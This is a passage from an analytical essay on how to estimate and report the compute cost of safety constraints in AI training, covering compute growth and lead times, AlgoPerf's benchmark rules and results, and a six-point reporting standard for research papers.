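That assumption is doubtful. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. A leading developer can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, but that share can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's share was only 10–15% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A slowdown in compute might also slow software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. If that is right,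 both parts of g would fall together.

The formula also treats m as constant at every scale. But m grows with scale if the constraint lowers the scaling exponent, and if the constraint raises the loss floor, the developer may wait forever. The formula also assumes that the constrained model benefits as much as an ordinary one from every new chip and algorithm. This seems unlikely for weight-sparse models, since today's chips are built for dense multiplication. Finally, the formula needs a definition of equal capability, and a different capability metric could change both m and g. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that effective compute has no meaning without such a metric.

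The formula assumes that training runs stay the same length, but a developer could instead use the same chips for longer. With a multiple of 1.41, a three-month run would take about five weeks more, which is less than the 2.6 months of waiting at g = 5. With a multiple of 100, the same run would take 25 years.

A rival's compute keeps growing too, so the constrained developer stays the same number of months behind after the delay ends. In Kokotajlo's scenario, where a project loses by being 100 days late, a multiple of 1.55 is enough to lose at g = 5, and a multiple of 2.9 is enough at g = 50.

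### The same multiple at different scales

For a small experiment, the formula doesn't apply. A student whose run takes ten hours on rented chips can leave it going for another four. A multiple of 1.41 adds $4,100 to a $10,000 run and $410 million to a $1 billion run.

Large amounts of compute also take longer to obtain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

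| Total compute investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

A constraint that multiplies the cost of training by 10 would raise a $1 million project to $10 million, and the developer can still rent that much compute almost immediately. It would raise a $30 billion project to $300 billion, which requires a new chip factory. These lead times apply to all of a company's compute, not to a single run, so a frontier developer can handle a small multiple by moving chips from other work and giving up what they were doing there.

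Data can run out as well. In compute-optimal training, using 100 times as much compute requires about ten times as much text. That much is easy to find for a small experiment, but a frontier developer may already be using most of the good text it has.

### What AlgoPerf requires

Researchers who study training speed have argued about baselines for years, and some now enforce rules for them. AlgoPerf, a benchmark that Dahl and colleagues designed for the industry consortium MLCommons, has the most thorough rules. Participants submit a training algorithm, and the organizers measure how long it takes to reach a target score on each of several tasks, such as translation and speech recognition.

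The organizers fix each target before the contest. They run four standard algorithms with 200 different settings each, pick the best run, repeat it 20 times with different random starts, and use the median result. A submission that doesn't reach the target within the time limit gets an infinite time for that task. All official runs use identical machines, and the organizers measure hours rather than steps because a participant could redefine a step. Each submission either gets 20 tuning trials from a search range declared in advance or has to tune itself during the timed run.

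Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report the latest results, for 13 submissions that each had to use one configuration on nine tasks. They show how much these rules matter:

- **The target.** The best version of Muon came sixth. When the researchers made every target 12% easier, it came first. Relaxing the targets by 10% cut the time that a standard optimizer, NAdamW, needed by about 95% on predicting advertising clicks but by only 25% on language modelling.
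- **The tuning.** With the best settings for each task, Muon had an average speed score of 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one configuration for everything, Muon fell to 0.93 and NAdamW to 0.99, so their order reversed.
- **The baseline.** Second place went to a submission called AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average to AdamW. Its settings phased the average in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last at most about 113,000. The submission was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, and it beat almost everything newer.
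- **The code.** Dividing Muon's extra calculations among the chips, instead of repeating them on every chip, raised its benchmark score from 0.38 to 0.42 with the same settings.

AlgoPerf can't test most safety constraints directly. It forbids changes to the model, which rules out weight sparsity, and it doesn't measure safety. A single target also gives only one point on the curve, and Muon's jump from sixth to first shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of target.

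Smaller contests also have useful rules. OpenAI's Parameter Golf compares models after at most ten minutes of training on eight chips. A new record must beat the previous one by at least 0.005 nats and include logs of several runs, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. The leaderboard for nanochat, a small open-source language model project, ranks entries by how long they take to pass a set benchmark score. *Leaderboard and optimization*, a guide to the project, says an improvement must also work at other model sizes.

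### A reporting standard

No existing benchmark covers everything needed to evaluate a safety constraint, but a reader can use these rules and the earlier sections to check any paper for six things.

1. **Whole curves.** The paper should give the loss of both models at every budget tested, with repeated runs where possible. Readers can then work out the comparison that suits their own decision.
2. **At least three scales.** A straight line fits any two points, so only a third can reveal a bend. The sizes should be far apart. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, gives a similar warning about a popular contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, since what works there may not matter above 100 billion parameters.
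3. **A tuned baseline.** *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, asks researchers to report the settings they tried, the number of trials, how they chose the winner, and whether every method had the same tuning budget. This can take a lot of compute. The team behind *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* trained 2,900 models and used about 30,000 GPU-hours. Researchers who can't afford that should say how little tuning they did.
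4. **All overheads.** The constrained model's total should include classifiers, rewriting, extra passes and tuning, in both FLOPs and chip-hours.
5. **Two controls for any safety gain.** One is a baseline with less training and the other is a smaller baseline, each matched to the constrained model's general loss or capability.
6. **A comparison chosen in advance.** The researchers should name the comparison, the test texts and the benchmarks before they see the results. This is practical even for large runs. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes how the Marin project published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters, which then did slightly better.

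A small laboratory may not have enough compute for all six. Publishing the curves, counting the overheads and choosing the comparison in advance require no extra training runs, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. The under-trained control takes fairly little compute, since it needs only a saved checkpoint and a short cooldown. Tuning and additional scales take the most compute, and a paper without them should limit its claims to the settings and sizes it tested.
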